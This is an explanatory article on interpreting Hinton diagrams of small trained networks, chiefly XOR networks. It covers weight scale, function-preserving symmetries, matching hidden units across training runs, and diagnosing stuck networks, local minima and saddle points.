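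Even a correct diagram of all nine numbers can mislead if it doesn't state its scale. Bland also tried his original weights with logistic units. The output was 0.4244 for 00 and 11 and 0.4366 for 01 and 10, which is hardly better than answering 0.5 every time. The hidden units' outputs never get close to 0 or 1, because their total inputs all lie between −1.5 and 1.5, where the logistic curve is far from flat. When he multiplied all nine numbers by 100, the network computed XOR almost perfectly. Multiplying by 5 is enough to bring the outputs to 0.11 and 0.85, close to those of the 1986 network.

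If each diagram is scaled to its own largest weight, the diagrams of all these networks look the same. The squares show which logical function each unit would compute if it were a step unit. Logistic units behave like step units only if their weights are large enough, which depends on w_max.

### A reading procedure

The same order of work suits all these networks: biases first, then each hidden unit's truth table, then the output.

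The first step is to check that the diagram includes the biases and that they are biases rather than thresholds. The next is to note the colour of each one. White means that the unit is on by default, and black means that it is off by default.

Next, work out when each hidden unit is on. With two binary inputs there are only four totals to consider: b, b + w₁, b + w₂ and b + w₁ + w₂. If the two weights are about equal, as in every hidden unit so far, it is enough to compare the area of the bias with that of one weight:

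| Area of the bias compared with one weight | White weights, black bias | Black weights, white bias |
|---|---|---|
| smaller | on if at least one input is on (OR) | on if neither input is on |
| one to two times as large | on if both inputs are on (AND) | on unless both inputs are on (NAND) |
| more than twice as large | never on | always on |

If the bias has the same colour as both weights, the inputs can only move the total further from zero, so a white bias means "always on" and a black one means "never on". If the two weights have different colours or differ a lot in size, the table doesn't apply and the reader has to check the four totals.

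The bias of the 1986 hidden unit is about a third the size of either weight, so even a rough judgement by eye puts it in the first row. A bias of 8.6 would be 1.3 times the size of either weight and belong in the second row. Near a boundary, the reader needs the numbers, because a bias that looks equal to a weight could be on either side, and the unit computes a different function on each side.

The reader interprets the output unit last, because its incoming weights make sense only alongside the hidden units' activities. For each input pattern, the reader multiplies each weight by the activity of its sender and adds the bias. It helps to write the result as a logical expression. The Stanford handbook chapter suggests calling the inputs A and B and putting each hidden unit's function in square brackets, as in its description of a trained 2-2-1 network, "[A OR B] AND NOT [A AND B]". For the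 XOR network in the handbook's accompanying software, columns beside the weights show each unit's bias, total input and activity, so the reader can skip some of the arithmetic.

Tveter gives a network to practise on. It has the same layout as the 1986 one, but training led to different weights:

| | input 1 | input 2 | hidden unit | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden unit | 7.1 | 7.1 | | −2.76 |
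| output | −4.95 | −4.95 | 10.9 | −3.29 |

Both biases are black, so both units are off by default. The hidden unit has two white weights and a smaller black bias, which makes it an OR unit. Its connection to the output is white, so it turns the output on rather than off. With one input on, the output unit receives about 10.9 from the hidden unit, against 4.95 from one skip connection and 3.29 from the bias, and comes on. With both inputs on, the black side grows to 13.19 and the output goes off. The reading is "[A OR B] AND NOT (A AND B)", with round brackets around the part that the skip connections handle without a hidden unit. The printed weights give outputs of about 0.07 for 00, 0.93 for 01 and 10, and 0.09 for 11. (Tveter's own figures differ slightly.)

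In this example, a reader can tell from the diagram alone that the hidden unit computes OR and that it excites the output, while the skip connections inhibit the output. The diagram is much less reliable for the last comparison, between the area of one white square and the combined area of two or three black ones. Few people could add those areas by eye and be confident that two black squares total less than 10.9 and three total more.

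Arithmetic is also needed to check whether a hidden unit is really "on" or "off". *Networks with Hidden Layers* (2001), a student tutorial based on a textbook by Plunkett and Elman, sets an exercise much like this procedure. Students draw a trained XOR network with its bias node, mark each connection as positive, negative or zero, and give the hidden units' activities for every input, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding works for the 1986 network, whose hidden activities are all below 0.02 or around 0.9. It fails for another of Bland's examples, a 2-2-1 network with these weights after conversion to biases:

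| | input 1 | input 2 | hidden unit 1 | hidden unit 2 | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden unit 1 | −5 | −5 | | | 7 |
| hidden unit 2 | −5 | −5 | | | −0.5 |
| output | | | 13 | −37 | −6 |

According to the table of areas, hidden unit 1 is a NAND unit. Hidden unit 2 has a black bias and two black weights, so it should never be on. The output unit would then copy the NAND unit and give 1 for 00, 01 and 10. Bland confirms that step units behave this way. But with logistic units, the same weights compute XOR accurately, with outputs of 0.0009 for 00, 0.995 for 01 and 10, and 0.0046 for 11.

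The difference comes from hidden unit 2. When both inputs are 0, its total input is −0.5 and its activity is 0.38. Rounding that activity to 0 would give the wrong answer, because the unit's weight to the output is −37. It therefore contributes about −14, enough to cancel the 13 from hidden unit 1 and let the negative bias turn the output off. When either input is on, hidden unit 2's activity is 0.004 or less and its contribution is close to 0.

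## Deciding whether two diagrams show the same solution

Tveter's network and the 1986 network are almost the same, though someone comparing their diagrams would probably conclude that training had found two different solutions. They have the same layout and solve the same task, but five of the seven squares in their diagrams have opposite colours. The hidden unit in the 1986 network is active when neither input is on and turns the output off, while Tveter's is active when at least one input is on and turns the output on.

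To tell whether two diagrams show the same solution, a reader has to know which changes to the weights leave the network's output the same for every input. These changes are called function-preserving symmetries. Small networks have three main kinds, and the type of unit determines which apply.

### Reordering the hidden units

An output unit adds up its inputs, so their order does not matter. Two hidden units can therefore swap places without changing the network's output, provided each keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. In the diagram, this swaps two rows of the first grid and the matching two columns of the second. A layer of H hidden units has H! possible orders, which is 2 for two units and 3,628,800 for ten.

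### Flipping a logistic unit

The logistic curve has the same shape when turned upside down and back to front. If σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + e^−x), then σ(x) = 1 − σ(−x). Suppose that a hidden unit has total input x and an outgoing weight v to a unit with bias c. Together, the hidden unit and the bias contribute

c + vσ(x) = c + v(1 − σ(−x)) = (c + v) − vσ(−x)

The right-hand side describes a hidden unit with the signs of its incoming weights and bias reversed and an outgoing weight of −v, feeding an output whose bias is c + v. If the hidden unit feeds several outputs, each output's bias needs its own correction.

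In the 1986 network, v is −9.4 and c is 6.3, so the flipped version is:

| | input 1 | input 2 | hidden unit | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden unit | 6.4 | 6.4 | | −2.2 |
| output | −4.2 | −4.2 | 9.4 | −3.1 |

With both inputs at 0, the hidden activity is now 0.10 instead of 0.90, and the output's total is −3.1 + 0.94 = −2.16, as before. With one input on, the total is 9.26 − 4.2 − 3.1 = 1.96, and with both on it is 9.40 − 8.4 − 3.1 = −2.10. The outputs are still 0.10, 0.88 and 0.11.

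Every square now has the same colour as in Tveter's network, whose numbers are between 6 and 25 per cent larger. Both readings of the hidden unit were correct, because turning the output off when neither input is on has the same effect as turning it on when at least one is. Whether a hidden unit "excites" or "inhibits" the output therefore depends on which of the two equivalent sets of weights training reached.

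The flip is simpler for units that use tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that reversing the sign of a tanh unit's input reverses the sign of its output, so the biases in the next layer need no correction.

The "mirror image" that Rumelhart and colleagues noticed between their trained and hand-built networks is a different relation, a symmetry of the task. It exchanges 0 and 1 in the inputs, which doesn't affect XOR but does change the network's output for other inputs. When both inputs are 0.25, the trained network gives 0.84 and its mirror image gives 0.50, so the two networks are different solutions.

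### When the size of a square means nothing

A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c then keeps the network's output the same.

A 2-2-1 network with ReLU hidden units and an output unit that sums its weighted inputs can compute XOR. In one solution, the first hidden unit has incoming weights of 1 and −1, the second has −1 and 1, both outgoing weights are 1, and all the biases are 0. The output is the absolute difference between the network's two inputs, which equals XOR when they are 0 or 1. In the Hinton diagram, all six squares fill their cells.

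If c is 10 for the first hidden unit, its incoming weights become 10 and −10 and its outgoing weight becomes 0.1. On a single scale, its incoming squares fill their cells, its outgoing square covers 1 per cent of a cell, and the second unit's three squares cover 10 per cent each. The two units still matter equally, but a reader might think that the first unit dominates the hidden layer, or that it barely affects the output.

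Multiplying each incoming weight by the outgoing weight that follows it avoids this problem. These path products are still 1 and −1 for the first unit, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. Flipping a logistic unit doesn't change its path products either, because the incoming and outgoing weights both change sign.

Weight decay makes the sizes of the weights partly meaningful again, because it favours small weights. Among rescaled copies of a ReLU unit, the sum of squares is smallest when the incoming weights (with the bias) and the outgoing weights have equal overall length. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights makes each hidden unit's activity reflect its contribution to the network's function.

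Flipping one ReLU unit does change the function, because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, so the flip leaves a remainder of x. In a group of units, however, the remainders may cancel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three hidden units:

| | input 1 | input 2 | bias | outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden unit 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
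| hidden unit 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| hidden unit 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The three remainders add up to (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) = −4, whatever the inputs are. The function therefore stays the same if we reverse the sign of every incoming weight and hidden bias, keep the outgoing weights, and lower the output bias from −6 to −10, even though the path products change sign. Such cases need a coincidence among the weights. Ramakrishnan proves that any set of weights has another arbitrarily close to it for which reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries.

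Step units allow even more variation in weights and biases, because their output depends only on the sign of the total input. Bland gives three versions of the network built from OR, NAND and AND, which differ only in the OR unit. Its two incoming weights are both 1 with a bias of −0.5, both 0.06 with a bias of −0.05, or both 10 with a bias of −9.9 (the biases are converted from thresholds). In every version, the unit's total input is negative when both inputs are off and positive otherwise, so the rest of the network can stay the same.

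In the version where the OR unit's incoming weights are 0.06, their squares cover only 4 per cent of their cells, because w_max is 1.5. In the version where those weights are 10, their squares fill their cells, while the NAND unit's incoming squares cover 10 per cent. A reader who judged importance by size would dismiss the OR unit in the first diagram and the NAND unit in the second, though both units are necessary in each version.

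Logistic units don't have this freedom. With weights of 0.06, the OR unit's activity would stay between 0.49 and 0.52 for all four input patterns. The table sums up the differences:

| Type of hidden unit | Flipping one unit | Rescaling one unit |
|---|---|---|
| step | allowed, with a correction to the next bias | incoming weights and bias by any positive number, nothing else changes |
| logistic | allowed, with a correction to the next bias | changes the function |
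| tanh | allowed, no correction | changes the function |
| ReLU | changes the function, except in special groups | incoming weights and bias times c, outgoing weights divided by c |

### How many copies a network has

A layer of H logistic or tanh units can be flipped in 2^H ways and ordered in H! ways, so each solution has 2^H × H! equivalent versions, counting the original. The 1986 network has one hidden unit, so it has two versions. A 2-2-1 network has 2² × 2! = 8 versions. Reed and Marks note that ten hidden units give 3.7 billion.

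These versions lie in separate wedges of the space of possible weights, and the wedges are identical apart from the symmetry. According to Reed and Marks, pure gradient descent stays in the wedge where it starts, so the random starting weights determine which version training reaches. Diagrams from different seeds can therefore look unrelated even if training did much the same thing each time.

Around 1990, Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether two networks could compute the same function without being flipped and reordered versions of each other. Héctor Sussmann answered the question in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. If two such networks give the same output for every input, and neither has a redundant hidden unit, then flips and reordering are enough to turn one into the other. The result also holds for logistic units, because σ(x) = (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. *Recovering a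 Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993) extended it, with some technical conditions, to tanh networks with any number of layers. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) deals with further symmetries, spanning at least three layers, that arise in deep ReLU networks.

The condition about redundant units is easy to check in a diagram. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists the ways in which a tanh unit can be redundant. Its outgoing weights may all be zero, so its incoming weights can be anything. Its incoming weights may all be zero, so it only adds a constant. Or two units may have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. If two identical units have outgoing weights of 3 and 3, weights of 10 and −4 would give the same output because they also add up to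 6, but the diagram would show a large white square and a medium black one.

Requiring two networks to match on every possible input is also a strong condition. XOR specifies the output for only four patterns, while a 2-2-1 network has nine parameters, so many networks can give the same outputs for all four patterns without being copies of one another.

### Sixteen XOR networks, two solutions

Bland counted the ways to build XOR from a 2-2-1 network of step units. Each unit can compute 14 functions of its two inputs, so there are 14³ = 2,744 combinations, and 16 of them compute XOR. He pointed out that these 16 come in pairs that differ only in the order of the hidden units. If flipped versions also count as the same solution, each solution has eight versions, so the 16 combinations reduce to two families of eight.

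In the table, A and B are the inputs. Flipping a hidden unit negates its function, so OR becomes NOR ("neither") and AND becomes NAND. Each row stands for two of the 16 combinations because the hidden units can be in either order.

| Family | One hidden unit | The other hidden unit | The output is on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| same colours | OR | AND | the first is on and the second is off |
| same colours | OR | NAND | both are on |
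| same colours | NOR | AND | both are off |
| same colours | NOR | NAND | the first is off and the second is on |
| mixed colours | A without B | B without A | at least one is on |
| mixed colours | A without B | not (B without A) | the first is on or the second is off |
| mixed colours | not (A without B) | B without A | the first is off or the second is on |
| mixed colours | not (A without B) | not (B without A) | they are not both on |

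You can easily tell the families apart in a Hinton diagram by the colours of the incoming weights. OR, AND and their opposites need two incoming weights of the same sign, while "A without B" and the other functions in the second family need one positive and one negative. A flip reverses both colours in a row, so it can't turn a matching pair into a mixed one. If every hidden row has a matching pair in one diagram and a mixed pair in the other, the diagrams show different solutions.

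The count also held for logistic units in Bland's search, though this is less obvious because they needn't be fully on or off. He tested many millions of sets of weights between −30 and 30, and the several thousand that computed XOR accurately fell into 16 clusters, centred on the same 16 combinations. Within a cluster, he could get from any solution to any other in small steps that were all solutions themselves, but he could never reach the centre of another cluster this way. The network that seemed to compute NAND until one did the arithmetic belongs in the NOR and NAND row of the table. Its puzzling second hidden unit is a NOR unit whose bias has drifted slightly below zero.

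Bland's figures also imply that some families are more common than others among random weights. With step units and weights drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero, about 0.076 per cent of networks compute XOR, and two-thirds of those belong to the mixed-colour family. Training may not find the families in the same proportions.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose two training runs of a 2-2-1 network with logistic units produced these weights. The first run produced Bland's OR, NAND and AND network with every number multiplied by 5.

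| | input 1 | input 2 | hidden unit 1 | hidden unit 2 | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| run 1, hidden unit 1 | −5 | −5 | | | 7.5 |
| run 1, hidden unit 2 | 5 | 5 | | | −2.5 |
| run 1, output | | | 5 | 5 | −7.5 |
| run 2, hidden unit 1 | 5 | 5 | | | −2.5 |
| run 2, hidden unit 2 | 5 | 5 | | | −7.5 |
| run 2, output | | | 5 | −5 | −2.5 |

The first step is to remove any redundant units and put the signs in a standard form. Farrugia-Roberts describes a method by Rüger and Ossen (1997), which flips every hidden unit with a negative bias and then sorts the units by bias, smallest first. In run 1, only the second hidden unit needs flipping. Its row becomes −5, −5 and 2.5, its outgoing weight becomes −5, and the output bias rises from −7.5 to −2.5. In run 2, both hidden units need flipping, and their corrections of 5 and −5 to the output bias cancel. After sorting, both runs have the same weights:

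| | input 1 | input 2 | hidden unit 1 | hidden unit 2 | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden unit 1 | −5 | −5 | | | 2.5 |
| hidden unit 2 | −5 | −5 | | | 7.5 |
| output | | | −5 | 5 | −2.5 |

For ReLU units, the first step is to standardise the scale. This means dividing each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. The weights of logistic and tanh units should keep their original sizes.

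Real runs never match exactly, so sorting can mismatch the hidden units. If one unit's bias is 2.4 in one run and 2.6 in the next, while the other's is 2.5 in both, sorting pairs each unit with the wrong partner. Similarly, when a bias is close to zero, a tiny difference decides whether the unit's signs get flipped. With two hidden units, it is safer to try all eight versions of one network and keep the one closest to the other network.

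Larger networks need an automatic method. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks with 256 or 1,024 hidden units trained from different seeds. It joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list, the unit's "signature". It then matches units with similar signatures using the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for finding the best overall pairing. It matches every network to an average network, recalculates the average and repeats. The signatures leave out the biases, which should be included for XOR because an OR unit and an AND unit can have identical incoming weights.

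Once the units match, one can redraw both diagrams with the same w_max and compare them square by square. If they still differ, the networks may compute different functions, and the training patterns alone may not reveal this. A mixed-colour network built from "A without B", "B without A" and OR, with weights the same size as those in the example network, gives outputs that differ from the example's by only about 0.04 on each of the four XOR patterns. But when both inputs are 0.5, it gives 0.15 and the example network gives 0.85.

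Theiss and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a larger scale, training 1,000 networks with two ReLU hidden units on XOR, with inputs of −1 and 1. Of these, 296 reached almost zero error. They described each hidden unit by the direction of its incoming weights, how far the line where it turns on is from the origin, and its rescaled outgoing weight. They measured the distance between two networks under both ways of pairing the hidden units and kept the smaller distance. These 296 networks fell into six groups of 88, 83, 34, 34, 32 and 25.

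The six groups form two families, of 156 and 140 networks, which correspond to the same-colour and mixed-colour families in Bland's list. Training therefore produced the two about equally often in this experiment. Theiss and colleagues simplified each group to one exact set of weights. In all six of the resulting networks, the output unit's total is about 0.71 or −0.71 for each of the four patterns, always with the correct sign. At the midpoint between the patterns, however, the same-colour networks output 1 and the mixed-colour networks output 0.

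Within a family, the three simplified networks compute exactly the same function throughout the square whose corners are the XOR patterns, and differ only for some inputs outside it. Whether they count as one solution or three depends on whether anyone will use such inputs. The researchers don't claim their six groups are the only possible ones, since another training method might find more.

### Comparing matrices square by square

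Some pairs of matrices need no matching, because their rows and columns already correspond. Modi and Rawat (2026) used Hinton diagrams to compare such a pair in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*. Their work builds on GLOM, Hinton's 2021 proposal for how a network could represent objects and their parts. One network turns a list of numbers describing a part, such as a nose, into a list describing the whole face, and a second network does the reverse. If the two networks agree perfectly, each weight matrix in the second should be the inverse of its counterpart in the first, exactly undoing what that matrix does.

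Modi and Rawat froze the first network and trained the second. For each of three layers, they drew the inverse of the first network's weights above the second network's weights. They report that the colours matched in every square, but the sizes differed in the third layer.

Comparing the squares by position makes sense here because a matrix has only one inverse and the order of its rows and columns is fixed. But training included a penalty that grew as the product of the two matrices moved away from the identity matrix, the result of multiplying a matrix by its inverse. This penalty pushed the second network's weights directly towards the inverse. The matching colours are therefore evidence that the training worked, but not that two networks arrived at the same solution independently.

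Matching colours also don't prove that the second network undoes the first. In the XOR network built from OR, NAND and AND, changing the sizes of three biases reversed every answer without changing any colours. A more direct test would be to multiply the two matrices and measure how far the product is from the identity matrix.

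## Following the weights during training and spotting a stuck network

Hidden unit 1 after 60 rounds of training is still hidden unit 1 after 120, so a reader can follow each square through a series of diagrams from the same run without first matching up the units, as long as the diagrams all use the same w_max. Printing the network's outputs beside each diagram also helps the reader spot a stuck network quickly, because its weights can change in much the same way as those of a network that has solved its task.

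### The encoder at three moments

Ackley and colleagues published an early series of this kind for their 4-2-4 encoder, a Boltzmann machine in which two hidden units are the only link between two groups of four visible units. In each of the four training patterns, one unit in the first group is on, along with the unit in the same position in the second. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so the two have four joint states, just enough to give each pattern its own code.

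All the weights start at zero. In each learning cycle, the procedure measures how often two connected units are on together when the training patterns fix the states of the visible units, and how often when the network runs freely. The weight between the units rises by 2 if the first figure is higher and falls by 2 if it is lower. The procedure also flips a few of the patterns' bits at random, because combinations that never occur would otherwise push some weights towards infinity.

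The diagram after four cycles is mostly black. The units in each group have begun to inhibit one another, so usually only one of them is on at a time. This captures the simplest regularity in the patterns and cuts the 256 possible states of the visible units to 16 likely ones. The hidden units do little at this stage except join in the inhibition.

After 60 cycles, white squares have appeared between the hidden and visible units, and the codes are taking shape. A visible unit's code is the pair of colours on its two connections to the hidden units. Units in matching positions in the two groups have developed similar pairs of weights, as they should. But the first and fourth units of each group share a code, a black square followed by a white one, so the network can't yet reliably tell their two patterns apart.

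The learning procedure can resolve such conflicts. When the network runs freely, the same hidden state supports both units, so they often come on together. They are seldom on together in the training patterns, so the weight between the two units keeps falling and their codes become more different. By 120 cycles, every pattern has its own code.

The 60-cycle diagram shows that the first and fourth units of the top group were competing for the same code, which is why the weight between them is as low as −30 in the last diagram. The reason is hard to tell from the last diagram alone, because any two units in a group exclude each other.

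The example also shows why the diagrams should share a scale. No weight can exceed 8 in magnitude after four steps of 2, so if −30 fills its cell, the largest possible square in the first diagram covers 27 per cent of its cell. If each diagram had its own scale, the early inhibition would look as strong as the final weights.

The encoder found all four codes in each of 250 runs. The median run took 110 cycles, but the slowest took 1,810, so a network isn't necessarily stuck if two units still share a code after several hundred cycles. A larger version, with eight patterns and three hidden units, found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs of 4,000 cycles and seven codes in the other four. Ackley and colleagues describe these seven-code states as local minima, where any small change to the weights would make the network worse. A diagram would show which two patterns shared a code, but not whether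 another thousand cycles would separate them.

### Bond diagrams and trajectories

Wejchert and Tesauro wanted to watch training continuously. Their bond diagram shows each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, whereas flat grids separate them. The area of a unit's circle shows its threshold. The bonds can show either each weight's current value or how fast it is changing. A Hinton diagram can show something similar if one draws each weight's current value minus its previous value.

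Their complaint that Hinton diagrams show change poorly led them to the trajectory diagram. This reduces all of a hidden unit's incoming weights to a single moving dot. Each weight gets a fixed direction on the page, like a spoke of a wheel, and the dot's position is the sum of the spokes:

P = Σ_k w_k (cos θ_k, sin θ_k)

where w_k is the k-th weight and θ_k is the angle of its spoke. The dot leaves a trail as the weights change, and its colour shows the error.

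Many different sets of weights put the dot in the same place. With evenly spaced spokes, for example, six equal weights cancel out, so the dot stays at the centre however large they become. The diagram is therefore useful for comparing the paths of two units but not for working out what either unit computes.

Wejchert and Tesauro used it on a network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output, which had to detect whether a string of six bits was symmetric. In successful runs, the two hidden units' paths either matched or went in opposite directions. These may well be two versions of one solution. Units with matching paths can't be identical, because two identical logistic units can do no more than one, and one isn't enough for this task. But they can have different biases, since the paths trace only the six incoming weights. Flipping a unit reverses the signs of its incoming weights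 and bias, so it can turn a pair with opposite weights and equal biases into a pair with equal weights and opposite biases, whose paths would match.

In failed runs, usually one hidden unit followed a normal path and the other diverged early. Wejchert and Tesauro attributed the failure to the signs of the diverging unit's weights. They had noticed that the weights into the hidden units acquired their signs early in training, and that later training mainly adjusted their relative sizes. The learning procedure could not then correct a unit with the wrong signs. In a Hinton diagram, that unit's row would match the colours of the other hidden unit's row in some columns and have the opposite colours in others.

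This account is plausible, but it comes from watching animations, and the paper doesn't say how many runs failed. "Early" also doesn't mean from the first step, since the encoder's connections between hidden and visible units were mostly black after four cycles and many later turned white. Rumelhart and colleagues saw a similar sequence in networks trained by backpropagation. On difficult problems, the inputs first turned the hidden units off, because an output near 0.5 is safer than a confident wrong answer. Some of the weights later became positive, but most stayed negative. A diagram full of black squares early in training is therefore not in itself a sign that the network is stuck.

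### XOR runs that stop halfway

In hundreds of XOR runs, Rumelhart and colleagues had only two failures. Both were 2-2-1 networks that ended in the same state, with correct outputs for 00 and 10 but outputs of 0.5 for 01 and 11. One network reached this state after 6,587 presentations of each pattern. More training enlarged its weights without improving its answers.

They explained that the second input turned on both hidden units, whose effects on the output unit then left it with a total of zero. A network that Lisboa and Perantonis published in 1991 behaves in the same way. These are its weights as Bland quotes them, rounded, with the thresholds converted to biases and the first hidden unit flipped:

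| | input 1 | input 2 | hidden unit 1 | hidden unit 2 | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden unit 1 | 5.5 | 13.7 | | | −1.1 |
| hidden unit 2 | −4.5 | 12.3 | | | 4.7 |
| output | | | 2.8 | −5.1 | 2.3 |

The problem is visible in the Hinton diagram, where the two largest squares are both white and both under input 2. They are much larger than anything else in their rows, so when input 2 is on, both hidden units are on whether or not input 1 is. The output unit then receives 2.8 − 5.1 + 2.3 = 0. XOR requires opposite answers for 01 and 11, but the output unit gets nearly the same input for both, and 0.5 is the compromise with the smallest squared error. For 00 and 10, the outputs are 0.11 and about 0.9.

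The size of the squares helps explain why training stalls. Backpropagation changes a hidden unit's incoming weights in proportion to y(1 − y), where y is the unit's activity. This factor is 0.25 when y is 0.5. With input 2 on, the total input to each hidden unit is at least 12.5, so the factor is 0.000004 or less. The other two patterns produce larger factors, but almost no error remains on them.

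The tiny signal that remains also pushes the output in the wrong direction. Hidden unit 1, which excites the output, is a few millionths less active for 01 than for 11. Hidden unit 2, which inhibits the output, is a few millionths less active for 11 than for 01. Both differences make the output slightly higher for 11, but XOR needs it to be higher for 01. Training can reduce the error a little by pushing both units closer to 1, which removes these differences. That makes the weights grow, as they did in 1986.

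In a series of diagrams with a shared scale, the squares would grow but keep their colours. If each diagram had its own scale, the squares would hardly seem to change. The squares may also grow in a network that has solved XOR if its targets are exactly 0 and 1, since its outputs can never quite reach them.

Stuck runs were more common when cybertronai repeated the experiment in 2026. Five of 30 runs of the 2-2-1 network had failed to learn XOR after 5,000 sweeps through the patterns, compared with one of 30 runs of a skip-connection network. That is too few runs to be confident that the skip connections helped. The successful runs took a median of 730 sweeps with the 2-2-1 network and 1,005 with the skip-connection network. The skip-connection network had needed 558 sweeps in 1986.

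The failure rate is higher, according to cybertronai, because it had no procedure for disturbing stuck weights, which it says the original experimenters used. Rumelhart and colleagues mention no such procedure in their account of the XOR runs. They say the stuck network escaped when they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, from 0.25 to 0.5 or more. Since cybertronai already used 0.5, its failures may be of a different kind.

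In one successful run, the network gave roughly 0.5 for every pattern for about 1,000 sweeps, and its weights stayed small. This stretch of very slow progress, called a plateau, ended when the weights grew quickly and the error fell. The five stalled runs may have been on a similar plateau, or they may have resembled the 1986 failures. All five classified about half the patterns correctly, which fits either state. Hinton diagrams would show which it was, because on the final scale a plateau would produce only small squares, whereas the 1986 failures would produce large ones. The diagrams would also show whether the two hidden units had become copies of each other, a possibility that cybertronai raises.

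### Whether the trap is a minimum

Rumelhart and colleagues called their stuck state a local minimum, but researchers disagreed for more than a decade about whether it was one. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) gives the usual definitions. At a stationary point, the slope of the error is zero for every weight. The point is a local minimum if no nearby set of weights has a lower error. It is a saddle point if, however close to it you look, some sets of weights have a lower error and others have a higher one. Training can become very slow near a saddle point, and the resulting plateau in the error is easy to mistake for a local minimum.

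Escaping with a higher learning rate doesn't show that a network wasn't in a true local minimum, because a large enough step can jump out of one. A long wait without progress doesn't show that it was in one, either. Bland complained that people were using "local minimum" for any place that backpropagation failed to leave within some number of steps, but whether it leaves in that time depends on the settings as much as on the network.

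Lisboa and Perantonis claimed to have found four types of local minimum in the 2-2-1 network and gave five examples, including the one in the table. Bland trained that network for another 10,000 steps. Its weights drifted outwards and the error hardly fell, as one would expect at a minimum. He then searched for a path from there to a solution that never raised the error, and found paths to two different solutions. He also found such paths from the other four examples.

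Before turning to these examples, he had tried backpropagation from 2,744 starting points, one for each combination of unit functions. It failed from 85 per cent of them, but he could connect every stopping point to a solution in the same way. He concluded that every minimum of the 2-2-1 network is a solution. The connecting paths often started almost level, whereas backpropagation takes the steepest way down. They were usually curved, and some weights had to move away from their final values before returning.

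This is strong numerical evidence but not a proof, since a search that moves in small steps could step over a narrow ridge. Hamey (1998) gave a proof in the same year, in *XOR has no local minima*. In *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers prove that the network has regions of local minima, where one or both hidden units are saturated (fully on or fully off) for at least two patterns. They also conclude that from any finite set of weights there is a path to zero error along which the error always falls, so their result does not seem to contradict Hamey's.

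Fukumizu and Amari reconcile the results by placing the supposed minima at infinite weights. The network in the table fits this description because both hidden units are saturated for 01 and 11, and the error falls ever more slowly as the weights grow. Strictly speaking, then, Rumelhart and colleagues' network was not at a local minimum, but in practice it would still have been stuck.

The result doesn't extend to all small networks. In *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999) showed that an XOR network with a third hidden unit does have a region of local minima with nonzero error. Still, saddle points seem far more common than minima. In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, Coetzee and Stonick computed many stationary points for two small problems and found that saddles vastly outnumbered minima.

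### What the squares leave out

A Hinton diagram shows a network's current weights, but whether they are at a minimum or a saddle point depends on the error at all nearby settings of the weights. Imagining a change to each square in turn isn't enough to tell which it is. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers give an example in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, using the XOR network with one hidden unit and skip connections. The weight from the hidden unit to the output is 1, the output's bias is −0.5 and everything else is zero. The diagram has one white square and one black square half its size.

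The hidden unit's activity is always 0.5, which cancels the bias, so the output is 0.5 for every pattern. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, the error (half the sum of the squared differences) is 0.32. Changing some of the weights gives these results:

| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.320 |
| one input-to-hidden weight from 0 to 1 | 0.323 |
| one skip weight from 0 to −0.25 | 0.324 |
| both input-to-hidden weights to 1 and both skip weights to −0.25 | 0.312 |

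This is a saddle point. Plotting the error against any single weight makes it look like a minimum, but lowering the error requires changing several weights together.

Two identical rows of hidden weights are a more useful warning sign. Suppose a network with one fewer hidden unit has reached its lowest possible error. Copying one of its hidden units and dividing the outgoing weight between the two copies gives a larger network that computes the same function. Fukumizu and Amari prove that this larger network is also at a stationary point, however the weight is divided. Under certain conditions, it is at a minimum when the two outgoing weights have the same colour and at a saddle point when their colours differ. Under other conditions, the reverse is true, or every division gives a saddle point. Which case applies depends on the network's remaining errors on the training data, so you can't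 tell from the squares alone. In the 2-2-1 XOR network, these points can only be saddles, because it has been proved to have no minima of this kind at finite weights.

Even a blank diagram doesn't show whether a network will stay stuck. In the skip-connection network, setting every weight and bias to zero gives another saddle point. When Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers started training there and updated the weights after each full set of patterns, the weights stayed at zero because the changes from the four patterns cancelled out. When they updated the weights after every pattern, the network left the saddle point and learned XOR.

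With weight decay, a network whose diagram is blank can be stuck in a local minimum. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues trained tanh networks with a penalty on the squares of all the weights and biases, which has much the same effect as weight decay. At every penalty they tried, the network with all its weights at zero was a local minimum that failed to compute XOR. The penalty also stops weights from growing without limit, which removes the kind of trap the 1986 network was stuck in.

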